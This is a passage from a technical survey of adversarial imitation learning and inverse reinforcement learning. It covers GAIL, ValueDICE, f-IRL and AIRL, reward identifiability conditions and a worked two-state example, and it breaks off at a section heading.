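| Reverse KL, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) | −log u | −1/u | −1 |
| Forward KL, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) | u log u | 1 + log u | 1 |

For a smooth f, the optimal output T depends on the state and action only through u. When the policy's occupancy measure matches the expert's, u equals 1 everywhere, so T is constant for every such divergence, and the reward −u log u is zero. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoids this result only because its discriminator has extra structure.

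The choice of divergence affects how the learner errs when it cannot match the expert exactly. Minimising the forward KL makes the learner cover everything the expert does, while minimising the reverse KL makes it concentrate on what the expert does most. Ghasemipour and colleagues compared both with behavioural cloning, which fits a policy to the expert's choices by supervised learning and ignores which states that policy leads to. They concluded that the adversarial methods do better with few demonstrations mainly because they match the expert's distribution of states.

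### Matching without new experience

GAIL's objective contains an average over ρ_π, so the learner has to collect new experience after every change of policy. ValueDICE, which Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019) introduced in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, removes that average for the reverse KL. It starts from a formula due to Donsker and Varadhan,

KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) = max over x of { E_ρ_π[x(s,a)] − log E_ρ_E[exp x(s,a)] },

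whose solution is x = log(ρ_π/ρ_E) plus any constant. Next it substitutes x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')], where the learner's policy chooses a'. The first average then telescopes, as in the flow identity, and only starting states remain:

min over π, max over ν of { (1−γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)] − log E_ρ_E[ exp( ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')] ) ] }.

The optimal ν is, up to a constant, the learner's Q-function for the cost log(ρ_π/ρ_E). When ρ_π = ρ_E, that cost is zero everywhere and ν is constant, so ValueDICE identifies the same occupancy as GAIL but doesn't identify a reward.

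One of its demonstrations uses a ring of states, where each action moves one step clockwise or anticlockwise. The expert's data covered only three neighbouring states, and ValueDICE learned to return to them from every other state. Returning is a reasonable default for an imitator, but it comes from the objective and is not evidence of what the expert would have done in those other states.

The method is less reliable with finite data. In *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) argue that small batches give biased gradients because the objective contains logarithms and exponentials of averages. They also argue that the substitution relies on an assumption that rarely holds during training, and that mixing in past experience, as ValueDICE does when demonstrations are few, changes the matching problem. The mixing does not change the exact solution, because ValueDICE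 adds the same past experience to both sides of the comparison, so the mixtures are equal only if the original occupancies are. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021) found that ValueDICE was sensitive to which algorithm had produced the demonstrations, and that it sometimes failed to learn the expert's policy on a simulated running robot. Kang cites work by Li and colleagues that attributes ValueDICE's gains over strong behavioural cloning entirely to network design and regularisation.

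### Matching transitions or states

A video of an expert shows states but not actions. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, adapt GAIL to such data by giving the discriminator pairs of successive states (s,s'). The same duality holds with a reward r(s,s'), and the solution matches the share of time the expert spends on each transition. Torabi and colleagues note that several policies can produce the same shares. If every action has positive probability, the transitions determine the policy in a visited state exactly when the next-state distributions P(·|s,a) of the actions are linearly independent. The two-state example satisfies this condition because each action leads to a different state. A third action that also led to state 2 would violate it, because the transitions could not distinguish that action from action 2.

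Matching only the time spent in each state discards more information. In the two-state example, the expert spends 31% of its discounted time in state 2, and so does an agent that moves there from state 1 with probability 0.45 and never leaves. The two agents earn the same return if the reward depends only on the state, but not otherwise. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, construct a game in which a learner spends exactly as much time in every state as the expert but averages a reward of −1 per step, while the expert averages 2/3.

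It is therefore surprising that Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) claim in *f-IRL* to recover the reward from states alone, for experts whose true reward depends only on the state. Their algorithm keeps an explicit reward r(s), trains a soft-optimal agent on it, and compares the states that the agent and the expert visit. It then updates the reward by gradient descent on an f-divergence between the two state distributions, which raises the reward of paths through states that the agent visits too rarely. Unlike a discriminator's reward, r(s) does not fade as the match improves, because the agent is always soft-optimal for the current r(s).

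The first half of the claim holds for discounted occupancies. Suppose two state-only rewards have soft-optimal policies with the same state occupancy. Under either reward, both policies receive the same average reward, so they must have equal entropy. Each policy is then soft-optimal for both rewards, and since the soft-optimal policy is unique, the two are the same. State occupancy therefore determines the policy, provided that the expert is soft-optimal for a state-only reward at the assumed λ.

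The second half, that the reward is correct up to a constant, requires a further condition on the dynamics. Two state-only rewards with the same policy can differ by w(s) − γE[w(s')|s,a] if this quantity does not depend on the action. In the two-state example, this is possible only if w(1) = w(2), so f-IRL's exact solution is the true reward plus a constant. But if the states fall into two groups and every action leads from one group to the other, adding one number to all rewards in the first group and a different number to all rewards in the second leaves the policy unchanged, because the agent alternates between the groups whatever it does. Under new dynamics that let the agent stay in one group, the original and altered rewards lead to different behaviour. Ni and colleagues base their proof on a theorem about adversarial inverse reinforcement learning that excludes such environments by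 a condition called decomposability.

f-IRL's results also depend on its assumption about the expert. An expert that likes action 2 and has no preference between the states behaves exactly like the true expert, so f-IRL would return a reward for being in state 2 and mispredict what happens after the swap. For the agent that never leaves state 2, f-IRL's policy would match the time spent in each state perfectly but still take action 1 in state 2 with probability 0.38. The gradient formula also relies on the 2008 maximum entropy model of path probabilities, which is exact only when actions have deterministic outcomes.

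### Survival bias

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the task if the agent collects rewards forever. But in many tasks an episode ends when the robot falls or reaches its goal, and programmers usually count every reward after that point as zero. The constant is therefore added only while the episode lasts, which changes the task. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that this distorts adversarial imitation. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, which encourages the agent to prolong the episode. A common alternative, log D, is never positive, which encourages the agent to end it.

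They illustrate the problem with an expert who walks from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, and a learner who goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 for the step from state 1 to state 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal, and 0 for the step back, which gives rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99 the expert's path earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the learner has no incentive to stop looping.

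This bias can make an uninformative reward look informative. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 and used no demonstrations. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning. On a task where a robot arm had to reach a block quickly, the positive reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. They correct the bias by treating the end of an episode as a state in which the agent remains forever, and having the discriminator learn a reward for that state. This restores the setting of Ho and Ermon's proof, in which the occupancy covers all future time.

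### Benchmarks and guarantees

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. With 80 demonstrations on a simulated humanoid robot, it scored about 10,200, against 9,575 for the expert and 1,397 for behavioural cloning. Behavioural cloning did better on Reacher, a simple arm. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs. Kostrikov and colleagues subsampled their own demonstrations in the same way. They say that this makes the task harder and that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when it has the full trajectories. GAIL also needed up to 25 million steps of practice on such tasks. Discriminator-Actor-Critic needed about a tenth as many because it reuses past experience. These scores measure the policy's return under the true reward, so they do not test whether the discriminator is a usable reward.

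The theory also concerns returns. If the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and the absolute differences between the two occupancies sum to ε, the learner's return is at most ε/(1−γ) below the expert's. For the learner with λ = 0.1 in the two-state example, ε is about 0.037, so the loss can be at most 0.074, and it is actually 0.018. The bound holds for every reward in that range, so it applies even when the learner doesn't know the reward. But it holds only under the dynamics in which the occupancies were close.

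*Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss when demonstrations and training rounds are both limited. With N demonstrations of H steps each and unlimited training rounds, the bound is proportional to H√(|S||A|/N), up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The paper also explains that starting from a behaviourally cloned policy had helped so little in earlier experiments because the randomly initialised reward soon made the policy worse. Initialising the reward to the logarithm of the cloned policy fixes this, because that logarithm approximates a shaped version of the true reward, and shaping does not affect differences in return. A reward can therefore speed up imitation in the original environment even if it fails when the actions' destinations are swapped.

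With several agents, learners that match the experts' occupancy exactly can still be exploited. Bergerault and colleagues show this for experts in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone, with a loss that grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ). A rival can steer the game into states that the experts never visited, where the match doesn't constrain what the learners do. If the experts visit every state, an exact match of states and actions does recover their equilibrium. Freihaut and colleagues proved a bound for behavioural cloning in such games in 2025, but it depends on a coefficient that can be infinite.

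## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with an unrestricted score

The log-odds of a GAIL discriminator fall to zero when the learner matches the expert, because they measure only how the two differ. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) builds the learner's known probability of choosing each action into the classifier, which then has to learn only a score for the expert's side of the comparison. This score does not disappear when the learner matches the expert. If it can be any function of state and action, it ends up as the logarithm of the expert's policy.

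### A classifier over whole trajectories

The idea comes from Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, who applied it to whole trajectories. Let q(τ) be the probability that the learner produces the trajectory τ, and let R(τ) be the sum of a learned score f(s,a) along it. In terms of rewards (Finn and colleagues use costs), the classifier is

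D(τ) = m(τ) / ( m(τ) + q(τ) ), with m(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that training also adjusts. Its log-odds are R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). Any classifier of this kind does best when its log-odds equal log p_E(τ) − log q(τ), where p_E(τ) is the probability that the expert produces τ. Since the program has already subtracted log q(τ), the best value of R(τ) − log Z is log p_E(τ), whatever the learner does.

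If actions have random outcomes, m and q both also contain the probabilities of the starting state and of each transition. These cancel in the ratio, and the log-odds become

Σ_t [ f(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ] − log Z.

Finn and colleagues show that training this classifier amounts to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Raising the score of one trajectory changes the classifier's objective at the rate p_E − m(p_E + q)/(m + q). In the maximum entropy method, it changes the log-likelihood of the expert's data at the rate p_E − m. The factor (p_E + q)/(m + q) corrects for taking samples from the expert and the learner, since nobody can sample from m directly. Guided cost learning, an earlier algorithm, uses the same correction. The learner's reward is the classifier's log-odds, so the learner maximises R(τ) plus its own entropy.

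The trajectory model describes a soft-optimal expert exactly only if transitions are deterministic. In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, log π_E(a|s) at each step is the reward plus the expected soft value of the next state, minus the soft value of the current one. With deterministic transitions, summing these terms along a trajectory cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the starting state, so f = r fits. If transitions are random, the sum also contains the difference between the expected and realised value of each next state, so the true reward no longer fits, although f = log π_E still does.

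For example, suppose one action always yields a reward of 1, and another yields 0 or 2 with equal probability. A soft-optimal expert takes each action half the time. With the true rewards, the trajectory model gives the certain outcome a weight of e, about 2.72, and the gamble a weight of (1 + e²)/2, about 4.19, so it predicts the gamble with probability 0.61. It also predicts that the gamble usually yields 2. To fit the data exactly, the model must give the gamble's two outcomes the same score.

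Cao and colleagues say that such methods tacitly assume a myopic expert, because the model makes action probabilities proportional to exp f, as if the expert considered only the immediate score and all states had the same future value. The model can fit a far-sighted expert only if f includes the future values. They conclude that the resulting score is not guaranteed to generalise to agents who face different transition probabilities.

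### From trajectories to single steps

The trajectory classifier also performed badly in practice. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained it on 50 demonstrations per task. On a simulated four-legged robot it scored 461, against 1,239 for their one-step method and 1,538 for the expert. On a simulated running robot it scored −671, against 1,840 for the one-step method and 1,811 for the expert. They found that a classifier of whole trajectories easily overfits and gives the policy a poor learning signal.

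Their one-step discriminator keeps a single term of the trajectory log-odds, f(s,a) − log π(a|s), which gives

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / ( exp f(s,a) + π(a|s) ).

Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy. The discriminator maximises E_ρ_E[log D] + E_ρ_π[log(1 − D)], as in GAIL. The derivative of this objective with respect to f(s,a) is ρ_E(1 − D) − ρ_π D, so the update raises f where D is below the expert's share of the data at (s,a) and lowers it where D is above that share. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Averaging −log π over the policy's actions gives its entropy, so the policy update is entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

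The one-step formula looks like the trajectory classifier applied to a single transition, but it is not the exact marginal. An exact classifier of state-action pairs has log-odds log(ρ_E/ρ_π). Writing d(s) for the share of time spent in state s, this is

log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s) + log( d_E(s)/d_π(s) ).

The program supplies only log π, so f must account for the rest. The best score against a given learner is f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)), which depends on the learner whenever the learner and the expert visit states with different frequencies. Kang therefore calls the one-step form a local surrogate. A true marginal would need to cover all the times and histories that could lead to the same transition.

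Fu and colleagues justify the surrogate by comparing gradients. The discriminator's gradient has the same form as the maximum causal entropy gradient, except that d_π(s) exp f(s,a) replaces the model's true share of time at each state-action pair. They say the two agree once the policy is optimal for f, but optimality is not enough. The soft-optimal policy is exp(Q − V), which equals exp f only if the soft value under f is zero everywhere. This holds at the final solution but may not hold during training. Kang makes the agreement a separate assumption.

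The two-state example shows the effect of the missing term. Suppose the learner starts by choosing at random, and each side then optimises fully in turn. The random learner spends 25% of its time in state 2, against the expert's 31%, so the best f includes a bonus for being in state 2. A policy trained on this f overshoots, taking action 2 with probability 0.657 against the expert's 0.622. The probability is 0.613 and then 0.625 in the next two rounds, and it keeps approaching the expert's.

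In practice, the policy changes in small steps. With the best f, the learner's average reward is −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), and a small step from the current policy reduces this divergence. Barde, Pineau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* that AIRL thus minimises a KL divergence, whereas GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

### What the saddle point determines

Fu and colleagues derive AIRL's solution from a theorem about generative adversarial networks. The theorem assumes the learner minimises the same objective that the classifier maximises, but AIRL's policy has a different objective. A direct argument leads to the same solution.

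Suppose f is the best score against π, and π is soft-optimal for f. The learner then earns −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) on average, which is at most zero. If it switched to π_E while f stayed fixed, it would earn the average of log(d_E/d_π) over the expert's states. This average is KL(d_E‖d_π), which is at least zero. Since no policy does better than π, both quantities must be zero, and ρ_π = ρ_E. The ratio of state shares is then 1, and in every state the expert visits,

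f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

the expert's soft advantage. The argument holds for random dynamics too.

At this point the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, as in GAIL, and the policy's reward f − log π is zero. In GAIL, the learned output is the log-odds, so it is zero too. In AIRL, the log-odds are zero because f equals log π, so the score contains the same information as the policy. Kang notes that an observer could get this information by estimating the expert's choice probabilities directly.

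The true reward is generally not a solution, even though it also makes the expert soft-optimal. The discriminator can output 1/2 only if the exponentials of f sum to one in each state. Under the true reward of the two-state example, they sum to 2 in state 1 and to 5.4 in state 2. If training started with the true reward as f and the expert's policy as π, the discriminator would output values between 0.62 and 0.88, and the next updates would move f away from the true reward. The objective has a unique optimum on the states the expert visits, but that optimum is the same for every reward in the behaviour-equivalent family.

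Barde and colleagues build this fact into the discriminator. Their method, adversarial soft advantage fitting, replaces exp f with a second policy π̃, which the discriminator learns. In the version for whole trajectories, the discriminator compares the product of π̃'s action probabilities with the product of the learner's. The dynamics cancel, and the best π̃ reproduces the expert's distribution over trajectories, whatever the current learner does. The method then copies π̃ into the learner and collects new data, so it needs no reinforcement learning step.

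The single-transition version assumes that the expert and learner spend the same share of time in each state, which Barde and colleagues acknowledge is wrong until the learner has recovered the expert's policy. They also derived a variant without this assumption, but it performed worse in the more complex environments. Overall, they report that their approach outperformed prevalent imitation methods on a variety of tasks. Its success is further evidence that imitation with this kind of discriminator doesn't require a separate reward.

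### Re-optimising the score under other dynamics

An agent trained on log π_E repeats the expert's old policy under any dynamics, not only in the two-state example. Take any new dynamics P' and any discount γ' below 1, and suppose that the soft value is zero in every state. Then

Q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + γ' · 0 = log π_E(a|s),

and the soft value this implies is log Σ_a π_E(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as supposed. The soft Bellman equation has only one bounded solution, so this is the solution, and the softmax rule returns π_E. In Cao and colleagues' formula for the rewards that fit a policy, log π_E is the case v = 0, where the term containing the dynamics disappears. Fu and colleagues call the soft advantage a "heavily *entangled* reward", because it judges each action by what was optimal in the training environment.

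Adding potential shaping does not help, even if the agent receives the shaping term for the state it actually reaches. Let the reward be log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ'v(s'), for any function v, and suppose that the soft value is v. Then

Q(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ'E[v(s')] + γ'E[v(s')] = log π_E(a|s) + v(s).

The log-sum-exp of the right-hand side over actions is v(s), so the supposition is again correct and the policy is π_E. The expectations cancel under any P' because the shaping term and the Bellman equation use the same next state. Shaping on realised transitions preserves the behaviour that the original reward produces, which here is the expert's old policy.

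Both proofs require the agent to have the same entropy weight that was used to learn f, which is λ = 1 here. Without an entropy bonus, an agent trained on log π_E would favour the expert's most likely actions and seek out states where the expert is predictable, because a near-certain action incurs almost no penalty. Its behaviour would then depend on the dynamics for a reason unrelated to the expert's goals.

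### The swapped actions

After the swap in the two-state example, action 1 leads to the rewarded state. The expert then takes action 2 with probability 0.3775, while an agent trained on AIRL's score still takes it with probability 0.6225.

After the swap, the expert would earn an expected discounted return of 0.62 from state 1. The agent trained on the score earns 0.38, less than the 0.5 it would earn by choosing actions at random. The gap is larger without the entropy bonus. The agent then always takes action 2, never leaves state 1 and earns 0, while the best policy earns 1.

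A shaped version of the score shows that we can learn little from agreement in the original environment. Let v be the expert's soft values, which are 1.948 for state 1 and 2.948 for state 2. The shaping term uses the state actually reached.

| State and action | True reward | Learned score, log π_E | Shaped score before the swap | Shaped score after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, action 1 | 0 | −0.97 | 0 | −0.5 |
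| State 1, action 2 | 0 | −0.47 | 0 | 0.5 |
| State 2, action 1 | 1 | −0.97 | 1 | 0.5 |
| State 2, action 2 | 1 | −0.47 | 1 | 1.5 |

Before the swap, the shaped score equals the true reward on every transition that can occur, so someone who compared the two in the original environment would find no error. After the swap, the score changes by just enough that the agent still chooses action 2 with probability 0.6225.

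The result is less certain if the learned score also takes the next state as an input. The saddle point determines f(s,a,s') only for transitions that occur in training, and all four transitions are new after the swap. The functions log π_E(a|s) and r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) agree on the old transitions, where r is the true reward and V is the expert's soft value. After the swap, the first makes the agent repeat the old policy, while the second makes it switch to action 1, as the expert would. Both fit the expert's data equally well, so the outcome depends on the form the designer gives the score, such as a reward plus a potential.

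## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning with a state-only reward

A free score ends up as the expert's soft advantage, which mixes the immediate reward with the value of future states. Fu and colleagues designed the main version of AIRL to separate the two. It restricts the score to

f(s,a,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g and h are learned functions of the state and s' is the state the agent actually reaches. The discriminator is still exp f / (exp f + π(a|s)). The terms in h have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the value of future states and leave g with the immediate reward. Fu and colleagues claim that if the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, g ends up as the true reward plus a constant, and h as the soft value plus a constant. The claim is correct, but it also needs a condition on how the states connect and an exact saddle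 point.

### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a true reward and a set of dynamics if both rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. In the two-state example, a reward is disentangled with respect to the two environments if it predicts the expert's behaviour both before and after the swap.

They state two theorems about such rewards. The first assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the dynamics are decomposable (a condition f-IRL's proof also relies on), and that some method finds a state-only reward for which the expert's policy is optimal. Under these assumptions, the reward found is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The second theorem is a converse, that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state.

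The converse has a short proof for learned rewards of the form r'(s,a). If every action leads to the same next state, a soft-optimal expert whose reward depends only on the state chooses actions uniformly. If r' favours some action, an agent trained on it will favour that action too, so the policies differ. Fu and colleagues instead prove the converse with an example. From a starting state, the agent visits A or B and then returns, receiving +1 on the way back from A and −1 on the way back from B. Giving these rewards on the way out instead leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the actions' destinations are then swapped, an agent trained on the altered reward repeatedly visits B.

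Fu and colleagues state the converse for rewards r'(s,a,s') that may also depend on the next state, and in that form it is false. The reward r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state, yet it has the same optimal policy as r under any dynamics, because it differs from r only by potential shaping. AIRL's score has this form, so an agent trained on the whole score, evaluated at the states the agent actually reaches, behaves exactly like an agent trained on g alone. Whether the reward transfers therefore depends on whether g is right, not on discarding h after training.

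### Separating the reward from the potential

Two states are linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step, possibly through different actions. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. Dynamics are decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Fu and colleagues mention that a connected environment meets this condition if the agent can stay put in every state. Each state then leads both to itself and to its neighbours, which links them.

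At an exact saddle point, f equals the soft advantage on every transition that can occur. With a state-only reward and deterministic dynamics, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s), so

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Write δ = g − r for the error in the reward and Δ = h − V for the error in the potential. Rearranging gives

γΔ(s') = Δ(s) − δ(s).

The right-hand side does not depend on s', so Δ takes the same value at every state that s can lead to. Linked states therefore share a value of Δ, and if all states are linked, Δ is a constant c everywhere. The equation then gives δ(s) = (1−γ)c for every s. So h = V + c and g = r + (1−γ)c, with the same constants that Kang derives.

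In the two-state example, each state leads to both states, so the two are linked. The saddle point requires

g(1) − 0.5h(1) = −0.974

g(1) + 0.5h(2) − h(1) = −0.474

g(2) + 0.5h(1) − h(2) = −0.974

g(2) − 0.5h(2) = −0.474.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives h(2) − h(1) = 1. If we set h(1) = 0, then g(1) = −0.974 and g(2) = 0.026, which are the true rewards of 0 and 1 with 0.974 subtracted from each. After the swap, an agent trained on g takes action 1 with probability 0.62, as the expert does.

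The solution did not use the third equation, which holds here but need not hold for every expert. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain a policy exactly when some function v satisfies, for every state and action,

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = γ( E[v(s')|s,a] − E[v(s')|s,a₀] ),

where a₀ is any fixed reference action and λ = 1. In the two-state example, the log-odds of action 2 must be the same in both states. No state-only reward fits an expert who takes action 2 with probability 0.62 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. For such cases Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small.

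The expert with a taste for action 2 also passes this check, so passing it does not prove that an expert cares only about states. AIRL therefore infers the wrong reward for that expert, in the same way as f-IRL.

### Rewards that depend on the action

Fu and colleagues first write the score with a reward g(s,a) and then recommend dropping the action. The restriction is essential. If g may depend on the action, then for any function h the choice

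g(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + h(s) − γh(s')

satisfies the saddle-point equation under deterministic dynamics. This is the formula of Cao and colleagues for all behaviour-equivalent rewards, with h in place of v. In the two-state example, the true reward, the taste for action 2 and the aversion to state 2 are therefore all exact solutions, and the objective cannot choose between them. The one that training reaches depends on details such as the networks' initial values.

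Identification therefore comes from restricting g to a function of the state. The term γh(s') − h(s), which identifies nothing by itself, lets such a g fit the expert's behaviour.

### Unlinked states

Not all states are linked in an example that Cao and colleagues use for a different purpose. An agent in state A can move to B or C. State C leads only to B, and B leads only to A. B and C are linked because A leads to both, but A is not linked to either.

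Suppose we add k to the reward in A and subtract γk from the reward in B. An agent that enters B loses γk and gains k one step later, which is worth γk when it enters B, so the two changes cancel. Every visit to A follows a visit to B unless the agent starts in A, so the agent's choices stay the same. AIRL's exact solution can contain any k. If a new environment let the agent remain in A, an agent trained with k = 10 would tend to stay there even if the true reward in A were poor.

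Cao and colleagues explain that, in general, the states are not all linked exactly when there is a set S₀ and a set S₁ that leaves out at least one state, such that the agent will be in S₁ at the next step if and only if it is in S₀ now. In the example, S₀ contains only B and S₁ only A. Cao and colleagues consider "decomposable" an unfortunate name for the condition, because the environments that fail it are the ones that split up in this way.

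The same problem arises when episodes start in a state that no action leads to. Only the difference g(s) − h(s) affects the score there, so the reward for that state could be anything. This matters only if the dynamics change so that the agent can return to the state. Kang notes that deterministic systems with little branching routinely fail the condition.

### Stopping before the saddle point

If the learner does not yet match the expert, the best score also contains the log-ratio of their state shares, log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)), which depends only on the current state. Under deterministic dynamics with all states linked, g absorbs the whole of it, and the best fit against the current learner is

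g(s) = r(s) + log( d_E(s)/d_π(s) ) + constant.

Unfinished training thus adds a bonus for states the learner visits too rarely. In the two-state example, with a learner that chooses at random, g is 1.30 higher in state 2 than in state 1, while the true difference is 1. This failure is milder than a GAIL discriminator's, because g also contains the true reward and the error shrinks as the learner improves.

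In practice the networks also fit imperfectly. Fu and colleagues report that rewards from the end of training are often hard to optimise from scratch, because they fit the current policy's behaviour and can lose the signal they gave earlier policies. To reduce this problem, Fu and colleagues train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations as well as the current one. If the policy has stopped changing over those iterations, all the samples come from the same policy and the exact solution is unaffected.

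### Random outcomes

When an action can lead to several states, the score usually cannot equal the soft advantage. The score contains h(s'), so it changes with the next state, but its target, log π_E(a|s), depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose each action in the two-state example reaches its intended state 90% of the time and the other state 10% of the time. State 2 is still worth 1 more than state 1, but choosing action 2 now raises the chance of reaching it by only 0.8. The log-odds of action 2 are therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the expert takes it with probability 0.599. The target for action 2 in state 1 is −0.513. With the true reward and soft values, the score is −0.463 if the agent lands in state 2 and −0.963 if it lands in state 1. These scores average to the target, but neither equals it. The score is the same for both outcomes only if h(1) = h(2), and then it is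 also the same for both actions.

Fu and colleagues suggest treating the score in stochastic environments as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. However, the discriminator does not average over outcomes before computing its loss. When the learner matches the expert, any difference between the score and log π on an individual transition increases the loss, even if it is due to chance. A flatter h reduces these chance differences, so training favours an h that understates how much the states differ in value.

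If episodes start in state 1, then at the point where neither the policy nor the discriminator can improve, h(2) exceeds h(1) by about 0.63 and g(2) exceeds g(1) by about 0.69, when both differences should be 1. The learner takes action 2 with probability 0.569, against the expert's 0.599, so it does not quite reproduce the expert's policy either. After the swap, an agent trained on this g prefers action 1, as the expert would, but too weakly, taking it with probability 0.569 instead of 0.599.

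Suppose instead that the score only has to be right on average over next states. Repeating the earlier subtraction gives, for every action,

γE[Δ(s')|s,a] = Δ(s) − δ(s).

The right-hand side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of Δ at the next state must be the same for every action. In the 90% example, Δ(1) must still equal Δ(2), because otherwise 0.9Δ(2) + 0.1Δ(1) would differ from 0.1Δ(2) + 0.9Δ(1). In other environments, Δ can vary between states and still have the same expected value for every action.

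Suppose an environment has three states, with the same two actions in each. One action always leads to state 2, and the other leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability. Every state is linked to every other. If Δ(1) = −k, Δ(2) = 0 and Δ(3) = k, the expected value of Δ is zero under both actions, so adding k to the reward in state 3 and subtracting it from the reward in state 1 never changes the expert's behaviour. The expert's choices show how it values an even gamble between states 1 and 3 compared with state 2, but not which of states 1 and 3 it prefers. If a new environment offers a direct choice between those two, the inferred reward could predict either.

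This example also contradicts the first theorem of Fu and colleagues, which doesn't assume deterministic dynamics. They conclude in the proof that all the states that s can lead to must have the same potential, but when the dynamics are random, only the expected potentials have to be equal. The example doesn't affect their separate theorem about AIRL's g and h, because that theorem assumes deterministic dynamics.

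Model-based variants of AIRL address the misfit. Kang discusses one by Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2024), which replaces h(s') with the expected value of h at the next state, computed from a learned model of the dynamics. The score then no longer depends on which next state happens to occur, so it can match the target as closely as the model's accuracy allows. With a perfect model and a state-only reward, this recovers the true difference of 1 in the 90% example. The variant does not help with the gamble, because the condition on expected potentials stays the same. Kang writes the variant with an action-dependent reward R(s,a), and in that form it also leaves every kind of shaping undetermined.

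### The conditions of Cao and Kim

The requirement that Cao and colleagues derive for state-only rewards applies to any method. Suppose that some state-only reward explains the policy, and that the observer knows the policy, the dynamics, γ and λ exactly. The reward is then determined up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions of the state whose expected next value does not depend on the action in any state. The averaged equation requires the same condition.

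They also show that checking the links is enough under deterministic dynamics, and under random dynamics if, in each state, the number of actions with linearly independent next-state distributions equals the number of possible next states. The 90% example meets this condition because it has two such actions and two next states. The gamble does not, because it has only two actions for three next states. In an extreme case, an environment has only one action, which can lead from any state to any other. All states are linked, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour contains no information about the reward. Cao and colleagues criticise the original decomposability condition for being imprecise about the role of actions. Their own condition is equivalent to one for observing two experts in different environments, according to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts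 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

Even when the reward is determined, it may be hard to estimate. If the actions in the two-state example reached their intended states only 55% of the time, the log-odds would be 0.05 times the difference in value between the states. To recover that difference, an observer would divide the measured log-odds by 0.05, which multiplies any error by 20. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the linear equations need to be well conditioned, because estimates of policies and dynamics always contain some error.

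*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies an expert who acts for a fixed number of steps under deterministic dynamics. The reward does not need to be state-only in this setting, because a known deadline provides extra information. On the last step of the two-state example, an expert with the true reward has no future to consider and chooses each action with probability 0.5. An expert with a taste for action 2 still takes it with probability 0.62, and the one with the strong aversion to state 2 takes action 2 with probability 0.993. Behaviour near the deadline therefore distinguishes rewards that produce the same behaviour when the deadline is far away.

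Their condition concerns a graph whose nodes are state-action pairs. If every node can reach every other, a long enough horizon determines the reward up to a constant exactly when the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no integer greater than one divides the length of every cycle. A single action that leaves the agent in the same state makes such a graph aperiodic. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer a mouse's preferences from its path through a maze should let the mouse stay still.

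This requirement is weaker than linking all the states. The environment with states A, B and C has cycles of two and three steps, so it is aperiodic, even though A is not linked to the other states. The two results are compatible because they concern different data. AIRL's theory assumes an expert with no deadline, whose policy does not change over time, so Kim and colleagues' condition cannot justify a reward learned from such an expert.

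They also give a counterexample with random dynamics. Whatever the agent does, the next state is equally likely to be any state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The expert cannot influence how often it visits that state, so it chooses actions uniformly to maximise entropy, just as it would under a constant reward. Kim and colleagues left the general case of random dynamics open. Cao and colleagues then gave conditions for it, including enough variety in how the possible action sequences distribute the agent's time across states.

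### The rank condition

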